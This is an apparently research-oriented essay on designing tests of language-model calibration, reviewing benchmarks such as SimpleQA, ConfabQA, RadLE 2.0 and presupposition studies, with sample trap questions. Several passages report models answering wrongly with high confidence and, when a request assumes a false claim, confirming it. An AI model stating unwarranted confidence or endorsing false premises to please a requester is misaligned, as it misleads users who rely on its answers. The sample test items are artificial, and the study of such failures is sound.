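| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall. Weighting the six sets equally gives 80% and 73%, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the mix of sets. HaluEval doesn't fit the comparison well, because the models only judged answers that the researchers supplied, 52% of which were correct by design.

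The logic puzzles show that how hard a question is depends on the model. Four models solved between 95% and 97% of the 86 puzzles, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved only 37% on average, but their average confidence was 78%. Averaging the results over all 11 models therefore gives figures that don't describe any of them.

These sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They told a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from official US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34% for a margin of one year, where the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, where it was 92%.

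Nobody picked these questions because a model had failed them, so selection can't explain the result. The result fits the idea that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Confidence responded much less in ordinary chat models than in models trained to reason before answering. When the best achievable score fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the chat models and by less than 2 in the reasoning models. But some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only answers without such signs, but that left fewer than 50 answers for each of those two models.

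### Banks built from earlier models' mistakes

Many developers of factual tests deliberately choose questions that models get wrong, because a test on which every model scores 95% can't rank them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This rule removes most easy questions and keeps nearly all the hard ones. If a model's four attempts are independent, a question it gets right 99% of the time has a 4% chance of being kept (1 − 0.99⁴). The chance is 34% for a question it gets right 90% of the time, and 94% for one it gets right half the time.

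In other respects, SimpleQA is a good guide to writing ordinary factual questions. Each question has one answer that won't change and is worded to specify the kind of answer, for example with "which city" instead of "where". A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty.

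Even a small share of wrong answer keys matters when testers keep only the questions a model fails, because a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key appears to fail it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. It misses 97 of those and appears to miss all 30 with wrong keys. If a tester keeps only these 127 questions, 24% of the keys are wrong, and the model's justified confidence on those items counts as overconfidence.

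GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA correctly and 61% wrongly, so the set produces both right and wrong answers. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and measured how often a model gave its most common answer. For OpenAI's o1-preview, however, this frequency roughly matched accuracy. Selecting the questions therefore doesn't inflate every measure of confidence, and selection alone is unlikely to explain why o1-preview's stated confidence was too high.

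In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), balanced the topics and kinds of answer, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. They also dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, or 12%, because sources conflicted or the wording was ambiguous. The original error estimate was 3%. The two teams used different criteria, but an earlier step may also have contributed to the difference. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, which would favour questions with wrong answer keys.

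Cleaning made the test easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were correct, rose from 55.1 on the original set to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then discarded questions that all the leading models had solved, and the score fell to 55.6. They fixed many faults in SimpleQA but again favored questions that models got wrong. From the original set to the new one, GPT-4o, one of the models used for filtering, lost 3.5 points, while o3 gained 1.9 and GPT-5 1.8. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the filtering models, lost about 4 points each. We would expect this pattern if filtering penalizes the models used for it and their close relatives, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point even though a related model was also used.

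Another Google test, FACTS Parametric, starts from a better-defined population of questions. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the test's developers collected questions that reflect what many users want to know and required that Wikipedia support every answer. A random sample of those questions would work well as a baseline, but the developers kept only the ones that were still challenging for models.

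AA-Omniscience is a much larger test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, it has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or removed unclear ones, and the developers used the results of leading models to keep the set difficult. Many of the questions are discipline-specific, but the method of selection raises the same problem. Jackson and colleagues also warn that GPT-5's phrasing may suit OpenAI's own models. They tell models to answer only if they know, and compute an index from the results:

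index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero but still count toward the total. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 answered another 39% wrongly, which was 64% of the questions it didn't get right, so its index was about 0. GPT-5 answered 49% wrongly, or 81% of those it didn't get right, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

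Those figures soon became outdated. Artificial Analysis reported that the top accuracy rose in 2026 to 57% for GPT-5.5 and then to 65% for Claude Fable 5, which also had the highest index in the later table, 43. Questions that were hard for the models of 2025 are easier for newer ones, so the hard-easy effect alone would reduce overconfidence on this set. Testers therefore have to compare old and new models at equal accuracy before concluding that self-assessment has improved.

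### Sorting facts by how well known they are

A tester can get a spread of difficulty without looking at any model's answers by sorting facts by how well known they are. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a question bank called ConfabQA this way. It has 784 items across four subjects and three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and facts from after the model's training cutoff.

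| Subject | Well-known | Obscure | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 42 | 45 | 119 |
| History | 33 | 37 | 127 |
| Culture | 34 | 34 | 121 |
| Cinema | 34 | 37 | 121 |
| Total | 143 | 153 | 488 |

The obscure facts test whether a model can recognize gaps in its knowledge that aren't due to recency. If a bank contains only famous old facts and recent ones, a model that has only learned to be wary of recent dates will seem to know what it doesn't know. An obscure fact, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), was probably in the training data, but a model can easily fail to learn it.

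Kazei ran the question bank on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. It answered 62% of the well-known items correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those from after the cutoff. All 147 of its abstentions were on items from after the cutoff; it never abstained on the obscure items, even though it got most of them wrong. Without the obscure items, a tester would have concluded that the model knew what it didn't know, when it may only have been reacting to a date.

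Nearly every question about events after the cutoff names a year. A simple classifier that saw only the question text could tell these questions from questions about earlier events with about 95% accuracy. A better design would name years equally often in all three categories.

The answer keys are weaker still. Kazei generated the items with Google's Gemini and didn't systematically check the answers before the experiments. The 400 items marked as unverified are all classed as post-cutoff. For the 384 marked as verified, the label means only that the source file named a source. An automated audit of 400 post-cutoff answers, itself unverified, flagged 22 wrong keys or false premises, 43 ambiguous questions and 63 groups of near-duplicates. Of the items supposedly from after the cutoff, 107 have recorded dates before it.

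The well-known and obscure categories are the useful ones for a baseline, but the line between them is subjective and doesn't mean the same thing in every subject. Across both categories, Qwen3-1.7B got 77% of the history questions right but only 27% of the cinema questions. Kazei dropped a fifth subject, sport, because the model got none of the 26 trial questions right, which left no correct answers to compare with the errors.

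A tester could replace the subjective judgement with a count, such as how often people open the encyclopaedia article about the subject. But such a count measures how familiar the name is, not how familiar the fact is, so a tester should rate the two separately and include some obscure facts about famous subjects. Otherwise the harder questions will tend to be about less familiar subjects, and the ordinary items can't help to separate the shared-difficulty and familiarity accounts.

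### Questions with known human difficulty

Psychologists have published sets of questions with the share of people who answered each one correctly. The best-known example is Nelson and Narens's set of 300 general-information questions (1980). In *General knowledge norms* (2013), Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues retested 299 questions with 671 students at two American universities and also recorded the students' confidence and common wrong answers. These norms give a tester a range of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model's failures, along with human confidence on the same questions.

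The norms become outdated, however. Tauber and colleagues note that most students in 1980 could name Tonto as the Lone Ranger's companion, but few could by 2012. The norms are also based on American students, so a question about baseball might be easy according to the norms but hard for most of the world. Human difficulty is also a poor guide to difficulty for a model, which may have been trained on thousands of pages about a fact that few students remember.

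The norms have also been public for years, so models have probably seen the questions with their answers. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, found signs of this in a German knowledge test. On 12 published questions, a version of Qwen3-1.7B they had trained on similar questions scored 81%, and their 316 participants scored 63%. On 24 new questions, the model scored 60% and the participants 65%. People found the two sets about equally hard, so the model's 21-point drop suggests that it had seen the published ones. With so few questions, though, a difference in topics could produce much of that drop.

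Published norms are therefore more useful as a template for new questions than as a question bank. A tester can write new questions on similar subjects and collect human results for them. Including some of the old questions for comparison would show how much prior exposure raises a model's accuracy, and whether its confidence rises by the same amount.

### Drawing and matching the baseline

It is safest to define the pool of baseline questions before seeing any answers. A tester might pick encyclopaedia articles at random from several bands of popularity and write one question about each, using the same rules for all of them. The tester must then remove faulty questions, checking those that models get right as carefully as those they get wrong. Checking only the failures would remove questions marked wrong because of a bad answer key but keep those marked right by luck.

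With 100 items in each of three bands, a strong model might get 95, 60 and 20 right, for 175 right and 125 wrong. A weaker one might get 70, 25 and 5 right, for 100 right and 200 wrong. Both models give enough right and wrong answers to estimate sensitivity. The tester can also compare the strong model's second band (60 right) with the weaker model's first band (70 right), where their accuracy is similar, instead of comparing averages over unlike sets.

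If a random draw gives too few hard questions, the tester can keep all the hard ones and a known fraction of the easy ones, then give the easy ones more weight to make up for those left out. In the earlier example, the tester who favoured errors kept a random third of the questions the model answered correctly. Counting each of those three times restores the original 75% accuracy and 75% confidence. Nobody can do this with SimpleQA, because it contains only the questions that passed its filter.

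To match ordinary items to traps, the tester needs an estimate of each item's difficulty. The estimate can come from a panel of other models, which avoids selecting on the errors of the model under test, or from that model's own accuracy over repeated attempts. Either way, some items will look hard only because of bad luck in those attempts and will look easier the next time. The tester should therefore match the items on one set of answers and check the match on a fresh set. The ordinary items and traps also need the same answer format, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

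## What do discipline-specific questions add?

Discipline-specific questions test whether a model assesses itself worse when a question calls for specialist training. These questions are usually harder than ordinary ones, and harder questions tend to produce more overconfidence in any field (the hard-easy effect). A model may therefore look overconfident about law only because the legal questions are harder. A test of the field-dependence account has to compare fields at equal difficulty.

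### Separating the field from the difficulty

Suppose a tester has 100 general questions and 100 legal ones. In both sets, Model D gets 90% of the easy questions right, with 85% confidence, and 40% of the hard ones right, with 65% confidence. But 80 of the general questions are easy, compared with only 20 of the legal ones.

The table also includes Model E, which resembles Model D on general questions but reports 75% confidence on every legal question. Sensitivity is again measured over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and ties count as half.

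| Model and questions | Field | Share correct | Average confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, all 100 per field | General | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| D, all 100 per field | Law | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| D, 20 easy and 20 hard per field | General | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| D, 20 easy and 20 hard per field | Law | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| E, 20 easy and 20 hard per field | General | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| E, 20 easy and 20 hard per field | Law | 65% | 75% | 50% |

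On the full question sets, Model D is overconfident by 1 point on general questions and by 19 points on legal ones, and its sensitivity is lower in law. Both differences come from the mix of easy and hard questions, and they disappear when the tester keeps equal numbers of each. Model E has the same accuracy and average confidence in both fields, but its confidence on legal questions doesn't help identify its errors. Only Model E's results support the field-dependence account.

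The tester should match the legal and general sets within each difficulty band, not just on average accuracy, and estimate difficulty in the same way as for ordinary items. Forty legal questions of middling difficulty could also give 65% correct, but without a contrast between easy and hard questions, sensitivity would probably fall. Matching by band excludes the hardest legal questions if no general ones are as hard. It also requires a large bank, because the sensitivity estimate is uncertain by about 15 points either way with 40 questions per field, and by about 5 with 400.

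### Differences between fields in trivia questions

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured how informative models' confidence was in different fields. He gave 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, to four small open-weight models: the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. He didn't ask for a stated confidence. He took the average log-probability that the model assigned to the pieces of its own answer, then calculated how much this revealed about whether the answer was correct:

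informativeness = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The result is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it identifies every error. An earlier version of the paper used meta-d′, which requires a choice between two alternatives, and open questions don't offer one.

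| Field | Llama 3 chat | Mistral | Llama 3 base | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

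Science and technology was the weakest field for all four models. The gap is wide for the Llama 3 chat model but only 0.005 for Gemma 2. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four answered the same 634 science questions, and some unusual ones could have lowered every model's figure.

These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper, in which Cacioli corrected the labels that mark answers right or wrong. His original scoring program often rejected a correct answer if the model put it inside a longer sentence. He compared the program's labels with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The new program accepts any answer that contains the right name.

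With the new labels, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models' to the third most informative. The earlier versions had also reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a perfect inverse rank correlation (−1). With the new labels, that correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second question set. The science result became more consistent across models, since the old labels had made geography Gemma 2's weakest field. Some scoring errors remain. In a further check across seven models, about 18% of the answers the new program rejected were correct. If science answers can be correctly worded in more ways than other answers, such as "salt" and "sodium chloride", these errors could still lower the science figures.

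The larger problem is that the fields may differ in difficulty, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for each one. Dividing by H(correct) adjusts for the overall share of right answers but not for the mix of easy and hard questions. On the full sets in the earlier example, Model D would score 0.21 on general questions and 0.13 on law, even though it treats the two fields identically. That difference is as large as many in Cacioli's table. His science questions also come from quizzes for the general public, so they are a poor test of specialist knowledge.

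### A pre-registered comparison of general and specialist questions

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) set out to compare general and specialist questions directly. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses, which makes it harder to fit a prediction to the results. They gave five open-weight models 78 general and 64 specialist questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They separately tested how models respond to the identity of the user and of people in a text. The error rates below are shares of attempted answers, so they exclude abstentions and requests for clarification.

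| Hypothesis | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H1: models make at least 15 points more errors on incomplete specialist questions than on complete general ones | 67.2% against 28.9% | Supported |
| H2: models still sound sure when they are wrong | 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" | Supported |
| H3: every model makes at least 10 points more errors on specialist questions | Gaps of 21.0 to 25.1 points | Supported |
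| H4, part 1: models choose pronouns by occupational stereotype | "She" 117 times and "he" once for nurses; "he" 73 times and "she" once for engineers | Supported, though not for teachers |
| H4, part 2: answer quality differs between lay and expert users | No difference in length between answers to patients and physicians; both were about 45% longer than answers to anonymous users | Not supported; quality not measured |
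| H4, part 3: models give experts fewer safety warnings | Warnings in 94.4% of answers to physicians and 89.6% to researchers, against 90.8% for anonymous users | Not supported |

H1 combines two changes, leaving out the subject and moving from general to specialist questions. The first raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, and the second raised it from 34.0% to 57.4%. Leaving out the subject raised the error rate about as much for general questions as for specialist ones. About a third of the responses to incomplete questions were requests for clarification or abstentions. The rest were answers, usually with no mention of any assumption. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging scored only 56% as a guide to which answers were wrong, where 50% is chance.

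H3, the hypothesis about fields, concerns accuracy. Sadi and colleagues don't report whether hedging was a worse guide to errors on specialist questions than on general ones, so their study doesn't test the field-dependence account. Even the difference in accuracy may have little to do with specialist knowledge, because 34 of the 64 specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions.

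The error rates for complete questions depended heavily on where the questions came from:

| Source | Group | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General | 18.4% |
| School geography exams | General | 64.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Specialist | 45.3% |
| Clinical knowledge exams | Specialist | 58.3% |
| Professional law exams (2 questions) | Specialist | 55.6% |

The school geography questions produced more errors than any specialist source. One reason is that 14 exam questions referred to answer options that the models weren't given ("Which of the following..."). Without those 14, the gap between general and specialist questions is still about 26 points, but the two groups come from different sources.

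The study departed from its registered plan in nine ways. Sadi and colleagues collected the responses again after finding faults in their first file of questions. They dropped two planned tests, one that repeated questions to check consistency and one with 30 questions about events after the models' training. They measured the length of answers instead of their completeness, and excluded four safety responses that failed with a server error. Their original analysis also ignored the pairing of complete and incomplete questions, but the paper reports the registered analysis.

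The other departures concern the scoring. Two raters each scored about half of the responses instead of all of them, with 600 scored by both. They kept no record of how they settled disagreements, and they rescored hedging after agreeing poorly the first time. Sadi and colleagues also changed 247 correctness labels, mostly because both raters had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. The raters had agreed about correctness on 92.5% of the responses they both scored, which shows that they applied the same rule but not that the rule was right.

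### A radiology test with an expert baseline

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a specialist test built by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, compares models with trained people on 50 difficult cases. A partly correct diagnosis earns half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning.

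The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, also measures self-assessment. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Respondents rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". A correct diagnosis earns more points at higher confidence, a wrong one loses as many points as a correct one would have earned, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, or ten points per case.

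The radiologists had a combined score of 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, had 758. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Claude Fable 5, but a test of accuracy alone would have ranked it first among the models, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists.

Respondents who behave very differently can also get the same combined score. One who answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 150 right and 50 wrong scores 1,000. So does one who gives 100 correct diagnoses with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the rest. A tester therefore needs the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions as well as the combined score.

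The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Because a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But the improvement from abstaining isn't enough to support the threshold account, because a model that can't tell which of its answers are right would also gain by abstaining if most of them were wrong.

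In RadLE 2.0, models score below radiologists on a combined measure of diagnosis and self-assessment. Because all the cases are from radiology, the results can't show whether models assess themselves worse there than in other fields. To test that, a tester could add equally difficult questions about everyday photographs, with the same confidence scale.

### Writing specialist items

A specialist should write each question, and another specialist in the same area should answer it without seeing the answer key. If their answers differ, the tester should rewrite or drop the question. General reviewers can check that a source contains the answer, but they may not notice that the field disputes it or that it holds only under certain conditions. Reviewers should also see each question exactly as the model will, which would have exposed the 14 questions with missing options. The scoring rule should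 cover responses that ask for clarification.

| Fault | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Several defensible answers | What blood pressure counts as high? | In the 2017 guideline of the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association, at what systolic pressure does stage 1 hypertension begin? (130 mm Hg) |
| An answer that has changed | What defines the kilogram? | Which physical constant has defined the kilogram since May 2019? (The Planck constant) |
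| A test of vocabulary only | What is the medical term for a nosebleed? | In England, how many years does a person normally have to sue over a broken contract? (Six) |

A good question has one answer that specialists would defend, and it names the guideline, country or conditions that make that answer correct. For facts that can change, the answer key should include the old answer, the date the current one took effect and the date someone last checked it. If a model confidently answers that a metal cylinder defines the kilogram, which was true until 2019, its knowledge is outdated, and the tester should count such errors separately from invented answers.

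Rare vocabulary can lower a model's confidence without making the question harder for it. The shared-difficulty and familiarity accounts both predict this, so a tester could mistake a reaction to jargon for a difference between fields. To check, the tester can write the same question in technical and plain language. The technical version of the contract question could be "What is the limitation period for an action founded on simple contract under the Limitation Act 1980?" If the model is equally accurate on both versions but less confident on the technical one, the wording lowered its confidence. The tester can also give lay readers definitions of the technical terms. If they can then answer the question, it tests vocabulary and little else. Questions with invented technical terms need separate controls.

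### Why experts and lay people should both answer

Results from experts and lay people help to show whether an item really needs specialist knowledge:

| Experts correct | Lay people correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | The item needs knowledge of the field |
| 90% | 85% | The item tests general knowledge |
| 15% | 10% | The item is very obscure, ambiguous or has a wrong key |
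| 40% | 70% | The key may repeat a popular simplification |

A tester needs both experts and lay people, because using only experts wouldn't distinguish the top two rows, and using only lay people wouldn't distinguish a question that needs training from one that nobody can answer.

The two groups also provide different baselines for self-assessment. Lay people show whether someone without the knowledge recognizes the gap and abstains, while experts show how well someone with training can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. A tester can give doctors and lawyers the same medical and legal questions, so that each group is expert in one field and lay in the other. If doctors' sensitivity is higher in medicine and lawyers' is higher in law, the difference can't be due to one group being better at self-assessment in general or to one set of questions being easier to judge. It may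 still reflect differences in accuracy, so the tester has to match for accuracy here too.

Experts aren't perfectly calibrated either. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew news report, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, the share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37%, while the professionals' confidence stayed very high. A model that is overconfident on equally hard cases may be making the same mistake as these professionals.

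## What makes a question a trap?

A specialist question is hard because few people have learned the answer. A trap is hard because a wrong answer comes to mind first, sometimes even to people who know the right one. Testers often lump together three kinds of trap that catch people for different reasons:

- A popular-error trap has a true premise and a correct answer, but most people give the same wrong answer.
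- A false-premise trap takes for granted something untrue about real people, places or things.
- A changed-detail trap copies a familiar question but alters one detail, so the familiar answer no longer fits.

Each example below comes with an untrapped twin, which is a question of the same form without the trap.

| Kind | Trap | Tempting response | Good response | Untrapped twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
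| Popular-error | What is the capital of British Columbia? | "Vancouver" | "Victoria" | What is the capital of Manitoba? ("Winnipeg") |
| False-premise | Why did Marie Curie refuse her second Nobel Prize? | Any reason | "She accepted it" | Why did Jean-Paul Sartre refuse the Nobel Prize? ("He turned down all official honours") |
| Changed-detail | On which mountains did Moses's ark come to rest? | "Ararat" | "The ark was Noah's" | On which mountains did Noah's ark come to rest? ("Ararat") |

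Popular-error traps mainly test the consistency account, which predicts high confidence in a repeated wrong answer, against the threshold account, which predicts some doubt. They can't distinguish all the accounts on their own, because the shared-difficulty and familiarity accounts often predict high confidence too.

False-premise traps test the presupposition account. If that account is right, a model that knows Curie accepted the prize will still give a reason when asked why she refused it. Changed-detail traps test the familiarity account, because nearly all their words come from a story that is common in the model's training data. They also contain a false premise, so a failure could support the presupposition account too, unless the tester varies the changed detail.

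### Confidence follows the popular answer

In 1975 the psychologist Asher Koriat published an experiment in which people guessed the meanings of words in languages they didn't know. They might have to decide which of "chou" and "mei" meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They got 58% right, where chance was 50%. Of the guesses they rated as wild, 54% were right, compared with 66% of those they felt surest about. People seemed to have some sense of which guesses were correct, even in languages that some of them had never heard of.

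Koriat suspected that certain guesses feel right to almost everyone and that confidence depends on this shared appeal. The appealing guess is usually correct, so confidence seems to reflect knowledge. In a second experiment, he included many word pairs that most people get wrong, and on those pairs people were more confident in their wrong guesses than in their right ones.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same pattern in general knowledge. He calls it the consensuality principle: confidence in an answer depends on how many people choose it, not on whether it is correct. He gave 41 students 105 questions with two options each and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students had chosen the same option. The last column shows the correlation between confidence and correctness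 within each student's answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Questions | Number | Share correct | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students chose the right answer | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Most students chose the wrong answer | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

(The paper gives the two percentages in the top row in the opposite order, but it describes the result as underconfidence, and its overall averages fit only the order shown here.)

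Better-informed students showed the same reversal as the others. Popular answers also came to mind faster, and students chose them more consistently when they answered the questions again. Speed and consistency are normally good signs that an answer is right, but both mislead when the popular answer is wrong.

Thirteen questions is a small sample, and Koriat had deliberately collected deceptive ones. But *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the same reversal across 16 experiments. Confidence rose with accuracy on questions most people got right, but fell as accuracy rose on questions most people got wrong. This limits what a random sample of questions can show. Random sampling protects a calibration test from question writers who favour surprising facts, but it produces mostly questions whose popular answer is correct, and those questions can't distinguish knowing the answer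 from agreeing with others.

Suppose two models each answer 100 ordinary questions and 100 popular-error traps, all with two options. Each model gets 80 of the ordinary questions and 20 of the traps right, and gives each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%. Model F reports 90% on three-quarters of its popular answers and a quarter of its unpopular ones. Model G reports 90% on three-quarters of its correct answers and a quarter of its wrong ones.

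| Model and items | Correct answers given 90% | Wrong answers given 90% | Average confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, ordinary | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 79.5% | 75% |
| G, ordinary | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 79.5% | 75% |
| F, traps | 5 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 79.5% | 25% |
| G, traps | 15 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 70.5% | 75% |

The two models perform identically on the ordinary items. On the traps, Model F's confidence predicts correctness worse than chance, while Model G's predicts it as well as it does on the ordinary items. If the tester pooled all 200 items, F's sensitivity would be 50%, which would hide how well it did on the ordinary items and how badly it did on the traps. The comparison also depends on the 20 traps that each model got right, since measuring sensitivity requires both right and wrong answers.

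Some current models are more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which asked six models to identify a teenager's writing, this was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right. The task required judging style, so the results are weak evidence about factual traps.

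*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), which is more relevant, sorted models' multiple-choice answers by how well known the chosen option was. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose little-known options and 3% of the time when they chose well-known ones, but their confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. The fall in accuracy depends partly on how often the well-known option was correct, but a sensitive model would still have been less confident where it was almost always wrong. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that confidence in wrong answers generally rose with the popularity of the question and answer together, which supports the familiarity account at least as much as the consistency account.

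### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this in 1981. Their participants had the relevant knowledge and knew that some questions might be faulty, but still gave the tempting answer to 52% of the altered questions, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). The rate fell to about 27% when participants judged statements that began with the altered name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark".

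Erickson and Mattson also varied the name. People missed the error more often when the new name was closely related in meaning to the right one, and the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon. One explanation is that people match a question only partly against what they remember, and accept it if the match is close enough.

The Nixon version helps separate two accounts of why models fail. If a model accepts Nixon's ark as readily as Moses's, it isn't checking the premise at all, as in the presupposition account. If it accepts Moses but rejects Nixon, it is checking the premise only roughly. Nixon is a famous name too, so the familiarity account can explain this second result only if it covers familiar combinations of words as well as single names.

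Early language models gave the tempting answer to these questions more often than Erickson and Mattson's participants did. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that a version of GPT-3 did so 72% of the time. One of its questions asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid" (the church is in Barcelona). Six months later, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reported that such biases had disappeared in GPT-4. But a model's training data may contain so much about Moses and the ark that the model can identify the trick without checking the premise. A new question bank therefore needs to change different details in less famous stories.

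### False premises about real things

Three older question sets shaped research on misleading questions. TruthfulQA (2021) mainly contains popular-error traps, which are based on common misconceptions. CREPE (2023) contains questions that people asked online, some of which rest on false assumptions. FalseQA (2023) contains deliberately written false-premise questions, along with corrected versions. All three are now mostly of historical interest, because they are public and newer models have probably seen many of the questions in training.

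In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models that reason before answering do better. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each, increasing how strongly the request assumed the claim was true. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, the neutral request asked the model to verify it, a stronger one called it "widely accepted" and asked for further evidence, and the strongest told the model to compile a report confirming it. For models with reasoning turned on, the table gives the share of responses that rejected a false claim or supported a true one.

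| Model | False claim, neutral | False claim, "widely accepted" | False claim, report demanded | True claim, neutral | True claim, report demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 76.4% | 58.8% | 80.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 63.4% | 29.6% | 63.8% | 81.2% |

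The demand for a report combines a false premise with an order, so some of the fall in that column may be due to models obeying the order. The "widely accepted" requests are better evidence for the presupposition account. They lowered the rejection rate for false claims by 8 to 15 points. For at least 8 in every 100 false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore rejected the claim when asked neutrally but not when the request assumed it was true. Stronger wording also made models support more of the true claims, so it pushed them towards agreement whether or not the claim was true.

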